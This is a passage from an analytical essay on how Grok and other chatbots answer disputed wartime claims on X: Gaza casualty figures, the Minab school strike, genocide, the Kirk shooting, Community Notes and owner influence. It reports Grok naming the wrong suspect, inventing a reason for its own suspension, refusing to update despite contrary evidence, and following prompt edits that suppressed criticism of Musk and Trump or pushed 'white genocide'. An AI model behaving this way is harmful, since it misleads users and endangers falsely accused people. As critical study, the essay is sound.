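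About 2.2 million people lived in Gaza before the war, so 680,000 deaths would be nearly a third of them. Spagat and colleagues estimated 8,540 non-violent deaths above the normal level by January 2025, or about one for every nine violent deaths. They rejected projections of four indirect deaths for each violent one as having no empirical basis. Their survey ended months before the famine in Gaza City, and they expect the ratio of non-violent to violent deaths to have risen since. Their estimate therefore can't rule out a far worse toll by September 2025, when Albanese spoke, but it is a good reason to find out where the 680,000 figure came from before repeating it.

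The error can also favour the other side. The reply "The ministry reports 74,812 deaths, but Israel says the figures are manipulated" leaves out the evidence on each claim, even though it sounds fair. The ministry's count is based on lists of named people. Israel's objection comes with no rival total, and two studies that could have supported it found an undercount instead. A fair reply can still mention the objection if it also gives the results of those checks.

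A chatbot can sometimes include a weak estimate in its reply. If people in the thread are already arguing about 680,000, leaving it out will look like evasion, so the chatbot can name who gave the figure and explain that no survey or count supports it.

### A reply that fits in a post

Suppose a user asks Grok in December 2026 whether "75,000 dead in Gaza" is true. Two sentences are enough:

> Gaza's Health Ministry has recorded 74,812 deaths as of 5 December 2026, including both fighters and civilians. Independent researchers think the ministry's count is too low. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths by January 2025, compared with the ministry's 49,090.

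This reply is under 240 characters, which leaves room for a link to the survey in a standard 280-character post. It omits the confidence interval, though writing "about 75,200" would at least hint at one. It also doesn't address whether the war amounts to genocide, which a death toll alone can't decide. If the argument is about how many of the dead were civilians, the second sentence should instead be "Israel said in January 2025 that it had killed nearly 20,000 fighters, which Hamas calls exaggerated without giving its own number."

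## Attributing responsibility and intent

Even an exact death toll leaves open who caused the deaths and why. Arguments about an attack often run five questions together, and each needs its own evidence:

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What the evidence showed for Minab |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Geolocated footage, satellite images, witnesses | Clear within about a day |
| Who did it? | Footage of the impact, weapon parts, military records | Strong within two weeks |
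| What did they know? | Target files, intelligence reports, warnings from staff | Partly known, from leaks |
| What did they mean to do? | Orders, messages, public statements, patterns of conduct | Mostly suggests an attack on a supposed military building |
| What should people call it? | The answers above, plus a legal or moral standard | Lawyers disagree |

An attribution of intent is a claim about what someone meant to do. Investigators can often answer the first two questions within days, because attacks leave physical traces. Evidence of knowledge and intent is usually in files that the accused party controls, so it can take months or years to emerge. A gunman who publishes a manifesto is an exception. A claim of responsibility is less reliable, because armed groups sometimes take credit for attacks they didn't carry out.

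### Who fired at the school in Minab

Within hours of the strike, accounts that favour restoring Iran's monarchy claimed that the Revolutionary Guard, which has a naval base next to the school, had misfired a missile. The picture they offered as proof came from Zanjan. The next day, similar accounts shared a screenshot in which the Guard supposedly confessed. According to New Lines Magazine, the screenshot came from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel, not from Iranian state media.

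Discrediting this evidence did not show who had fired. The magazine's reporter wrote on 2 March that the question would stay open without weapon fragments or footage of the impact, and a chatbot could have given the same answer that day.

Better evidence arrived quickly. Raw Story's *'Unconscionable'* (2026) recounts a New York Times report of 5 March that the school was damaged around the time US forces were attacking the naval base. Two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible but had not reached a conclusion, according to The Times of Israel (2026). Iranian state media then released a video of the strike and pictures of missile parts, which Michigan Public (2026) describes as showing signs of Tomahawk missiles. Bellingcat compared the video with satellite images and also identified a Tomahawk, according to the Asser Institute's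 *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Neither Iran nor Israel is known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the US military's investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible.

Iran's government had an interest in blaming the United States, so the missile parts it displayed would be weak evidence on their own. But the preliminary finding came from officials on the opposing side, whose own institution it embarrassed, and agreement between two hostile parties is much harder to explain as propaganda.

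The official statements were less clear. President Trump said in March that the attack "was done by Iran". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an interviewer that "we never target civilians", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth's statement is about intent and could be true even if a US missile hit the school. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) recounts that by June Trump was saying "Nobody did that on purpose". That comes close to an admission, but in September AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted responsibility.

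A chatbot could easily get this wrong by relying on a respectable source. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026), a law professor's analysis from March, begins by stating that the Pentagon "has conceded responsibility". Only a leaked preliminary finding existed then, so a reply that called it a public admission would have been false.

Little is known about what Grok told users on this question. ASL19 lists responsibility among the disputes about the strike, but links to Grok's replies without quoting them. Grok's replies placing the video in Peshawar or Kabul are better documented. They also affected the argument over blame, because if no strike had taken place, nobody was responsible for it.

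### Whether it was a mistake

The school building had once been part of the Guard compound, but a wall had separated them for about a decade. A December 2025 satellite image in Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows the wall and people in front of the school. According to the preliminary finding, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, used coordinates from an intelligence database that still listed the building as part of the compound.

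Later leaks suggest that staff had reasons to doubt the database. Three sources told CNN that the military, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Crust News says Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI.

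These accounts all describe people who believed they were attacking a military building and failed to check. They come mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to have the strike seen as a mistake rather than as deliberate. According to TRT World's *Iran slams 'calculated' US school strike as war crime at UN* (2026), Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the strike a "calculated, phased assault" on the school, but no public evidence supports his claim.

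In September, a fact-finding mission of independent experts created by the UN Human Rights Council published the most detailed official finding so far. It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the missile had not strayed from the base next door. It also found that the United States "acted wilfully", which it defined as acting recklessly (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission considered the failure to identify the school worse than negligence.

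Readers can easily mistake this for a finding that the United States wanted to hit a school. Anzalone writes in the first sentence that the US "intentionally targeted a school building". That is accurate about the building, but attackers can target a building intentionally without knowing that it is a school. The evidence therefore supports the claim "America deliberately bombed a girls' school" if "deliberately" means that the missile hit the building it was meant to hit, but not if it means that the attackers knew children were inside. A chatbot asked about that claim has to say which meaning it is judging.

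The legal classification of the strike depends on the same distinction. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, argues that the strike appears to have broken the rules against attacking civilians and civilian buildings, but that the war crime of attacking them requires intent and knowledge. Joseph Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), thinks the failures may fall short of a war crime but go well beyond an ordinary mistake. Orenstein suggests using US military law, which would only require prosecutors to show that someone culpably neglected a duty. The UN mission, by contrast, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

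Much of this disagreement is about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime and which crime applies, so new facts about the strike might not end it. The mission's standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, its findings are not binding, and the US government did not answer its requests for information. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

A reply to a user who asks whether America bombed the school on purpose could be:

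> US missiles hit the school, according to Bellingcat and a leaked US military finding. The evidence suggests that US forces mistook it for part of a naval base. A UN mission found the attack reckless and a possible war crime, which the US disputes.

### Genocide and the need to prove intent

People arguing about Gaza often dispute whether the word "genocide" applies. The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as any of five kinds of act, such as killing members of a group or imposing living conditions meant to destroy it, committed with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Lawyers call this specific intent. Killing many civilians, even unlawfully, isn't genocide without it. Intent differs from motive, so a government that tried to destroy a group in order to win a war could not use its military motive as a defence.

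Governments seldom announce such an aim, so courts usually infer it from statements and patterns of conduct. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears cases between states, accepts conduct alone as proof only when genocidal intent is the one inference a court could reasonably draw from it. In 2007 the court found that the massacre of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 was genocide. It accepted that other mass killings had happened in the Bosnian war but did not find that they were genocide, so a death toll alone can't settle the question.

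The strict test also means that a court could reject the charge even if genocidal intent were the most likely explanation, as long as another explanation was reasonable. Canada, Britain, Germany and other states urged the court, in a separate case against Myanmar, not to apply the test so rigidly that findings of genocide become nearly impossible. Amnesty International has made the related argument that, in Gaza, an aim to defeat Hamas can coexist with an aim to destroy Palestinians as a group.

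Several bodies have concluded that Israel has committed genocide. Amnesty International did so in December 2024, and the Israeli human rights groups B'Tselem and Physicians for Human Rights Israel followed in July 2025. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry chaired by Navi Pillay, a former judge, found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention. It inferred intent from statements by Israeli leaders and from conduct such as the restriction of food and medical supplies. The International Association of Genocide Scholars passed a resolution reaching the same conclusion with 86% of the votes, though fewer than a third of its members voted.

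Israel and the United States reject the charge of genocide. Israel says it is fighting Hamas, not Palestinians as a group, and cites its evacuation warnings and the aid it has let in. Britain's government wrote in September 2025 that it had not concluded that Israel was acting with genocidal intent. The historian Danny Orbach and colleagues, in a study for an Israeli research centre, dispute the evidence behind claims of deliberate starvation and indiscriminate bombing. These positions are not equally independent, since Israel is the accused and the United States supplies it with weapons.

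South Africa brought a case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts, but it has not ruled on whether Israel has committed genocide. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time of the order, later explained that it had found it plausible that Palestinians had a right to protection from genocide. She said it had not decided whether the accusation itself was plausible, although people often say that the court found genocide "plausible". The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant in November 2024 on charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity, but not genocide.

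### Grok's answers around its suspension

X briefly suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025. AFP reported that when the account returned, Grok told users it had been suspended for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Grok cited the ICJ, the UN and Amnesty. The ICJ had made no such finding, and the UN's Pillay commission did not publish its conclusion until five weeks later.

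Grok's replies after the suspension were inconsistent. One reply reported in the press called war crimes likely but genocide unproven, and pointed to the unfinished court case. That was closer to the legal position than Grok's earlier statement, but it could lead readers to think that "unproven" meant "untrue".

Screenshots of Grok's differing answers can't show that xAI changed the model's instructions, because users worded their questions differently and the model can answer the same question differently each time. Grok's account of its own suspension, which many people were ready to believe, is no better as evidence. Grok also gave users several other explanations, including a technical fault, and Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason. A model has no access to a moderation decision unless someone includes it in the input, and without that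 information, any reason it gives is a guess.

### Naming an attacker too early

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok named the wrong person as the suspect before the authorities identified Tyler Robinson on 12 September. Grok eventually acknowledged the error, but by then the innocent person's name and face were spreading on X.

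Officials also made a mistake that day. The FBI director announced that the agency had a suspect in custody, then said it had released the person after questioning. A chatbot that waited for "an official source" could still have accused someone who had nothing to do with the killing.

Once the authorities had named Robinson, users wanted to know which political side to blame. Some of Grok's replies called Robinson a registered Republican and others a nonpartisan voter, according to CBS News. Voter records showed no party affiliation. Even a correct answer would have been weak evidence of motive, because millions of people register with each party and almost none commit murder. Days later, prosecutors charged Robinson with murder and quoted text messages in which Robinson allegedly wrote of having had enough of Kirk's "hatred". If authentic, those messages are direct evidence of motive, but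 nobody searching X on the first day could have found them.

### When to give a judgement

A chatbot can report who blames whom and on what evidence, give its own judgement with a stated level of confidence, or decline. Reporting the accusations works well in the first days after an event, as long as the chatbot also states how strong the evidence is. The reply "Iran blames the United States, and monarchist accounts blame Iran" would have been accurate on 1 March, but it would have made a forged confession look as reliable as any other source.

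Critics object that answering "sources differ" protects the guilty, and after 11 March the Minab strike supports their objection. As with death tolls, a government could keep responsibility "disputed" by denying it. Waiting for an official finding can be even worse, because in this case it would have let the accused government decide when Grok could answer. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report (Amnesty International USA, 2026). On 19 May the head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). According to Crust News, Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

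The Kirk case supports the opposite worry, that an early verdict can wrong an innocent person. Both worries fit into a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is right, *W* the harm of a wrong accusation, and *S* the harm of staying silent about a right one. Naming the culprit does more good than harm on average if:

p × S > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (W + S)

If wrongly accusing a private person does 19 times as much harm as staying silent about a guilty one, the chatbot should name the person only when it is more than 95% sure. If wrongly blaming a government does four times as much harm as silence, the threshold is 80%. These ratios are invented, but a private person plausibly deserves the higher threshold, since strangers may threaten them at home and they have no press office to reply. Silence also does less harm when a better answer is coming soon. Police named a suspect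 in the Kirk case within two days, while the Pentagon kept its findings on Minab secret for months.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, and Grok placed the Minab video in three different countries with equal confidence. The estimate must therefore be justified by evidence, such as a formal charge or a weapon identification that independent analysts agree on, rather than by the model's confidence alone.

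The threshold applies separately to each of the five questions. For Minab, a chatbot can now state confidently that US missiles hit the school, say that a mistake about the target is the most likely explanation, and attribute the term "war crime" to the people who use it. On the first day of the Kirk case, a chatbot should have confirmed the shooting and declined to name a suspect or a motive.

Genocide calls for attribution, because a chatbot has no evidence on intent that the commission and the court lack, and because the verdict depends on how strictly one applies the legal test. The reply should not treat the missing judgment as a point for either side. The ICJ ruled on Srebrenica twelve years after the massacre, and the killings were genocide throughout that time. A user who asks "@grok is Israel committing genocide?" could get this answer:

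> A UN commission, Amnesty and B'Tselem have concluded that it is. Israel and the US reject this. The main legal dispute is whether Israel intends to destroy Palestinians as a group. The International Court of Justice is hearing the case and has not ruled.

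## Wording the verdict and correcting it

Most people who tag Grok under a doubtful post want a "true" or "false", but the replies suggested above for Minab and Gaza contain neither word. A one-word verdict is easy to understand but doesn't show which part of the post the chatbot checked. A longer reply can show that, though readers may disagree about what the verdict was.

### How clear Grok's verdicts are

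Wack and Warren measured both the verdicts and how reliably people could recognise them. They took a 10% random sample of the replies that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, which gave them 47,899 requests. After they excluded requests about deleted posts and about replies, 36,675 requests on 29,294 posts remained. They recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of these.

Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 coded each answer as true, false, mixed or declined. If a post had several answers, the first one coded true or false counted. Of the 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. Leaving out rhetorical requests raises the share of true verdicts among the true and false ones only slightly, from 51.4% to 53.2%.

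Two people also coded 100 of the answers. When both saw a true or false verdict, they agreed 99% of the time. Across all four categories they agreed 84% of the time, and each agreed with Claude 74% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether an answer was mixed. People in the middle of an argument probably won't always agree on the verdict either, since even people looking for it didn't.

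A mixed verdict can also obscure that a post is right about its main point. Wack and Warren gave 600 of the questioned posts to a search model from Perplexity without showing it Grok's answers. Perplexity resolved 167 of the claims that Grok had called mixed, and rated 100 of them accurate. It rated a claim accurate if the main point held, even if some details were wrong. Perplexity makes mistakes too, but the result suggests that Grok often gave a mixed verdict where "true, except for one detail" would have been more useful.

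Suppose a post reads "A US missile hit a school in Minab and killed 160 children." If Grok called it "partly accurate, with some details disputed", people who deny the strike could quote that. A clearer reply would rule on the main claim first and then correct the detail:

> Yes, a US missile hit the school, according to Bellingcat and a leaked US military finding. But 160 children is too high. Airwars has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children.

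Some posts get the facts right and still mislead. X displayed 171 Community Notes under posts that Grok had called true. In 57.3% of these notes, the writer called the main claim false. In 37.4%, the writer didn't dispute the main claim but objected to the framing, missing context, an outdated fact or a minor detail. A model sorted the notes and nobody checked the results, so the shares are approximate. When a post is accurate but misleading, the chatbot can confirm the fact and then state the objection, for example "The figure is correct, but it is from 2019."

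### Why true posts need confirmation

People can be wrong by believing a false post or by doubting a true one. A review of 67 experimental articles, which Wack and Warren cite, found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. Warnings can add to the problem, because some measures against misinformation also make accurate reports seem less credible. The people who dismissed the real photographs of the graves in Minab needed confirmation that the photographs were real.

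Community Notes can't fill this gap, because X never displays notes marked "not misleading". Raters do not seem to dislike such notes. On the posts in the sample, 60.6% of the ratings on "not misleading" notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% of those on notes that called a post misleading. X stopped giving "not misleading" notes a status in March 2022, after raters often objected that the post didn't need a note. It later resumed rating them, and X says in its documentation it plans to display them.

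Professional fact-checkers could confirm more true claims if they chose different claims to check. Wisconsin Watch, an American news organisation, answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 73.7% of its checks in one large dataset had a verdict of true. The median share of true verdicts was 1.1% for the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks in that dataset.

A confirmation still has to name the claim it covers, or the poster can show it off as approval of the whole post.

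### What the developers' rules say

Several developers publish rules for how their models should handle political questions. They wrote these rules mainly for private chats, but the rules are also relevant to whether a public reply should give a verdict or present several views.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, sets different rules for factual and moral questions. The model should answer a factual question with the position that has the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side, but it should plainly call fundamental human rights violations wrong. If a topic has several significant views, the model should give each one space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. If there is no valid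 opposing view, it should answer directly and avoid "false neutrality".

OpenAI gives "Is genocide justified?" as one example of a question with a plain answer. That example doesn't help with "Is Israel committing genocide?", which depends on evidence and a legal test. The rule about giving each view proportionate space is more useful there, because a chatbot following it could report who has reached which conclusion without treating every denial as equal to an investigation. But the rule also takes into account how widely people accept a view, so a popular falsehood could get more space than the evidence justifies.

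Under the rules in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should be factually accurate on any topic, prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, and avoid giving unsolicited political opinions. It should also try to present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". That test is hard to apply an hour after a missile strike, when nobody knows enough to agree. Later, a government can exploit it by denying established facts.

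xAI's instructions from July 2025 are more about how to search and whom to distrust. That month, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. It also told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to RTÉ. A third-party copy of a slightly later prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), extends the assumption of bias to X users. For controversial questions, it tells Grok to look for sources that represent all parties.

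| Developer | When to give a plain verdict | When to present several views |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The question is factual, or no valid opposing view exists | The question is moral, or several significant views exist |
| Anthropic | The facts are well established | People lack consensus on the facts or the values |
| xAI, July 2025 | No test in these lines, but "politically incorrect" claims are allowed | Controversial questions call for sources from all parties |

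Searching for sources from all parties is sensible, but it doesn't determine how much weight each source deserves. For Minab, the search would turn up both Bellingcat's analysis of the missile and the forged confession from a pro-monarchy channel. The instruction about bias covers only "subjective viewpoints", so it shouldn't apply to Bellingcat's analysis, but a model may not make that distinction reliably.

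OpenAI's approach of sorting questions by type suits public threads best. A chatbot should answer "Did a US missile hit the school?" with a verdict. It should answer "Was it a war crime?" by explaining who thinks so and why, and "Should the United States have attacked Iran?" by giving the main arguments on each side. Many requests also contain a false assumption, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle such requests.

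A company's written rules are an uncertain guide to how its chatbot behaves. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as partly a target. When Anthropic sent models 1,350 pairs of political requests from opposing sides, Grok 4 treated the two sides evenly in 96% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and GPT-5 in 89%. Another Claude model graded the responses. The differences between the companies' published rules don't predict these scores. The test was mostly about American politics and included tasks such as writing essays and jokes, so it doesn't measure how well the models judge disputed facts.

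### When ten people ask about the same post

A well-worded verdict settles little if the next person to ask gets a different one. Before a Community Note appeared on the AI-generated airport video that DFRLab studied, 31% of Grok's replies wrongly confirmed that it showed damage in Tel Aviv. If every reply has that chance of being wrong and the replies are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* people gets a confirmation is:

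P = 1 − (1 − 0.31)<sup>n</sup>

For ten people this gives 1 − 0.69<sup>10</sup>, or about 98%.

| People who ask | Chance of at least one wrong confirmation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 98% |

The chance that at least one of the ten gets a reply that does not confirm the video is even higher, at more than 99.99%. People on either side can therefore almost always find an answer that suits them, by asking again or looking through the replies to others, and share a screenshot that leaves out the other nine.

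A more accurate model would help the typical user much more than it would hinder someone looking for a wrong answer to screenshot. Grok answered 312 requests about the airport video. Even with a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong confirmation among 312 independent replies would be about 96%.

Real replies aren't independent, because they come from the same model and often from the same search results, so errors tend to occur together. If every reply were identical, the chance of a wrong confirmation would stay at 31% no matter how many people asked. For ten people, the chance is probably between 31% and the 98% calculated for independent replies. In the airport case, Grok contradicted itself within a minute, so its replies were far from identical.

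Contradictions look much rarer in Wack and Warren's data, partly because most posts in the sample have only one verdict. Of 19,042 posts, 233 (1.2%) received both a true and a false verdict. At most 4,530 posts have two or more verdicts, because the sample contains only that many verdicts beyond the first on each post. At least 5% of the posts with two or more verdicts therefore received conflicting ones. The sample also covers only about a tenth of the matching requests, so it misses many contradictions.

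X could avoid contradictions by keeping one shared verdict for each claim in a post. The first request would start a check, and everyone who asked later would get the same verdict, with the time of the last update. The rest of the reply could vary, because users ask different things about a post. X would also need to recognise the same video in other posts.

Sharing an answer doesn't make it more accurate. With a 31% error rate, there would be a 31% chance that everyone got the wrong verdict. But X could put more effort into one shared answer than into each of 312 separate ones, for example by running the model several times and using the majority verdict. If the errors were independent, the chance of a wrong majority would be about 18% with five runs and 9% with eleven. If every run relied on the same misleading report, this wouldn't help. The main benefit of sharing an answer is that a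 correction would reach everyone who asked afterwards.

### Community Notes written by a model

A displayed Community Note is already a shared answer, but it usually comes late. In the past, notes became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened (*Needs More Ratings*, 2026). X has tried to get more notes written by letting developers connect AI programs that propose them, while human raters still decide which ones appear (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another arrangement, called Collaborative Notes, in which a model drafts a note after users flag a post and contributors rate the draft.

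Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT tested an AI note writer on X. They presented the results in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, and *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* gives the full account. Their program searched the web and X, judged whether it had enough evidence for a note, wrote one and ran quality checks before submitting it. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 people gave the two sets 108,169 ratings.

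| Result | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Share that X displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Share with "not helpful" status | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, at least partly because they started later. An AI writer can't see a post until enough users have flagged it, while a person can write a note at any time. The scoring system also favours notes with more ratings. To make a fairer comparison, the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes did slightly better. The share that would qualify for display was also higher, but that could be due to chance.

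Raters considered the AI notes more neutral in language and better sourced than the human ones. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories. It was small or absent on AI-generated content, so these notes help least with the pictures that Grok also struggles to check.

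The ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was accurate. A confident note with good-looking links could be rated helpful and still be wrong, as might have happened with the note about the Boston protest if raters hadn't checked its links. The program also wrote a note only when it judged the evidence sufficient, while Grok answers almost every request. The test therefore supports letting a model draft notes for people to approve more strongly than it supports instant answers that nobody reviews.

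### When Grok would not back down

Correcting a chatbot in public can be difficult. Grok repeated its wrong answer about the burning street in Tehran even after X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told it to follow the Community Note. According to RTÉ, Grok replied that it had rechecked footage from the BBC, Al Jazeera and AP and found no report of that exact scene. It concluded, "Real events yes, this video no." The lack of a report was weak evidence against the video, since news organisations film only a small part of any city under attack.

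Bier's reply probably reached the model with no more authority than any other post in the thread. That has an advantage, because if a chatbot changed its verdict whenever someone important objected, important people and their impersonators could easily get the verdicts they wanted. The Persian signs and the note should have changed Grok's answer, regardless of who mentioned them.

When someone challenges a verdict with new evidence, the chatbot should search again and state what it compared. If a displayed Community Note contradicts the verdict, the chatbot should stop repeating it until it has addressed the note's evidence. The operator also needs a way to mark a disputed answer as under review in every thread, because arguing with the chatbot under one post can correct only that conversation at most.

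### Deleted replies and visible corrections

Some wrong answers are simply deleted, as Grok's first reply about the Glasgow fire was. Deleting a reply stops new readers from seeing it in the thread, but it doesn't tell earlier readers that the answer was wrong. It also leaves no correction to compare with any screenshots still circulating, and researchers lose the record of the reply.

In most cases, X should leave the wrong reply in place, label it clearly and notify the people who asked. Grok could also post the correction in the same thread:

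> Correction: I said this fire was in Tel Aviv. The video shows the fire at Glasgow Central Station on 8 March 2026.

Deleting a reply is better when it falsely accuses a private person of a crime, because leaving the name visible continues the harm. A short notice can still state that Grok named the wrong person, without repeating the name.

Earlier corrections also came slowly. In July 2024, hours after President Joe Biden left the presidential race, Grok wrongly told users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, which implied that Kamala Harris could not replace him on the ballot there. Grok then answered only paying subscribers, in private, but other people's posts spread the claim to millions. Grok repeated it for more than a week, until it was corrected on 31 July, according to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024). On 5 August, the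 top election officials of five states asked Musk in an open letter to fix the chatbot.

Later that month X changed Grok to direct people with election questions to Vote.gov, a US government website. Referring people to an official source works well for ballot deadlines, because the authorities set them. It would work badly for a question such as who bombed a school, where the official source may be one of the accused.

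### Who is legally responsible

The regional court in Hamburg has held xAI responsible for a false reply by Grok. On 6 August 2025, Grok gave a German user a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a German campaign organisation, with the claim that a large share of its funding came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

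The court's order of 23 September 2025 bans xAI from spreading the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025). The reply was still online then, 48 days after Grok posted it. The court found that xAI had made Grok's statements its own by presenting them on the @grok account. Because Grok describes its answers as based on facts, the court expected users to give them extra weight, and it rejected the idea that users discount a statement because an AI wrote it.

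Grok ended the reply by naming a German news programme and parliamentary reports as its sources, but it gave no link. Under Wack and Warren's coding rules, that would count as naming a source, so some of the 30.4% of answers in that category may be just as hard to check.

The Hamburg order is a limited precedent. The court issued it as a preliminary injunction, without an oral hearing. xAI had to show that the claim was true but, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes, made no submission on that point, so the court never had to weigh evidence for it.

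A Munich court reached a similar result against Google on 28 May 2026. It held the company directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and granted an interim injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews*. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the answers. The court disagreed and noted that the cited sources didn't support the statements, as *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports. Google plans to appeal. X's warning that Grok may be confidently wrong might not protect xAI in that court either.

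Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, may soon address the wider question. The parties have permission to appeal to it in a case about a medical practice whose website chatbot gave its doctors false specialist titles, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

These cases are all German, and courts elsewhere may decide differently. Personality rights also cover only some of Grok's errors. Campact could sue because the false statement was about Campact. When Grok says a burning street in Tehran is in Los Angeles, it may mislead thousands of people without giving any of them similar grounds to sue, so the correction depends on X.

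## Keeping the owner's views out of the answers

X decides which of Grok's mistakes get a correction, and xAI decides how Grok produces its answers. Elon Musk controls both companies and takes part in many of the arguments that users ask Grok to settle. Owner influence is any way that the views or interests of a chatbot's owner change its answers. It can happen without an order from the owner, because employees and models can both predict what the owner would like.

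| Route | How it changes an answer | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator edits the instructions that come before every question | Yes, if the operator publishes the text actually in use |
| Training | The developer chooses what the model learns from and which answers to reward | Hardly at all |
| Choice of sources | The operator steers searches towards some outlets or tells the model to distrust others | Partly, if the reply has links |
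| The model's idea of whom it speaks for | The model looks up the owner's opinion and adopts it | Only if the service displays the model's reasoning |

### An instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and then looked at the reasoning it displayed. The reasoning referred to an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Under this instruction, which was in the system prompt, the model was supposed to disregard a critical article even if a search found one. Someone who read only the answer would not have known that anything was missing.

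Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed the change on an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Fortune (2025), Babuschkin said the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, Musk was not involved, and xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out. Even if all of this is true, one person could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without anyone checking. Users caught the change only because xAI let people see the prompt.

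### "White genocide" in a baseball thread

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk was born. It raised the subject with a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and with people who had asked about animals and taxes. Musk and President Trump were promoting the claim at the time. Czopek found no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers.

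xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out, mention any consequences. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor the bot constantly. It later blamed the same modification when Grok told users that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

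The modification had more control over what Grok discussed than over what it concluded. In the reply that Czopek quotes, Grok called the claim "highly debated" but added that South African courts and officials had called it "imagined", so Musk's critics and supporters could both have quoted the reply.

People noticed this case because the subject came up in answers to unrelated questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users might have taken the replies for ordinary answers. The documented cases of owner influence are therefore likely to be the clumsy ones.

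### The July 2025 prompt and the antisemitic posts

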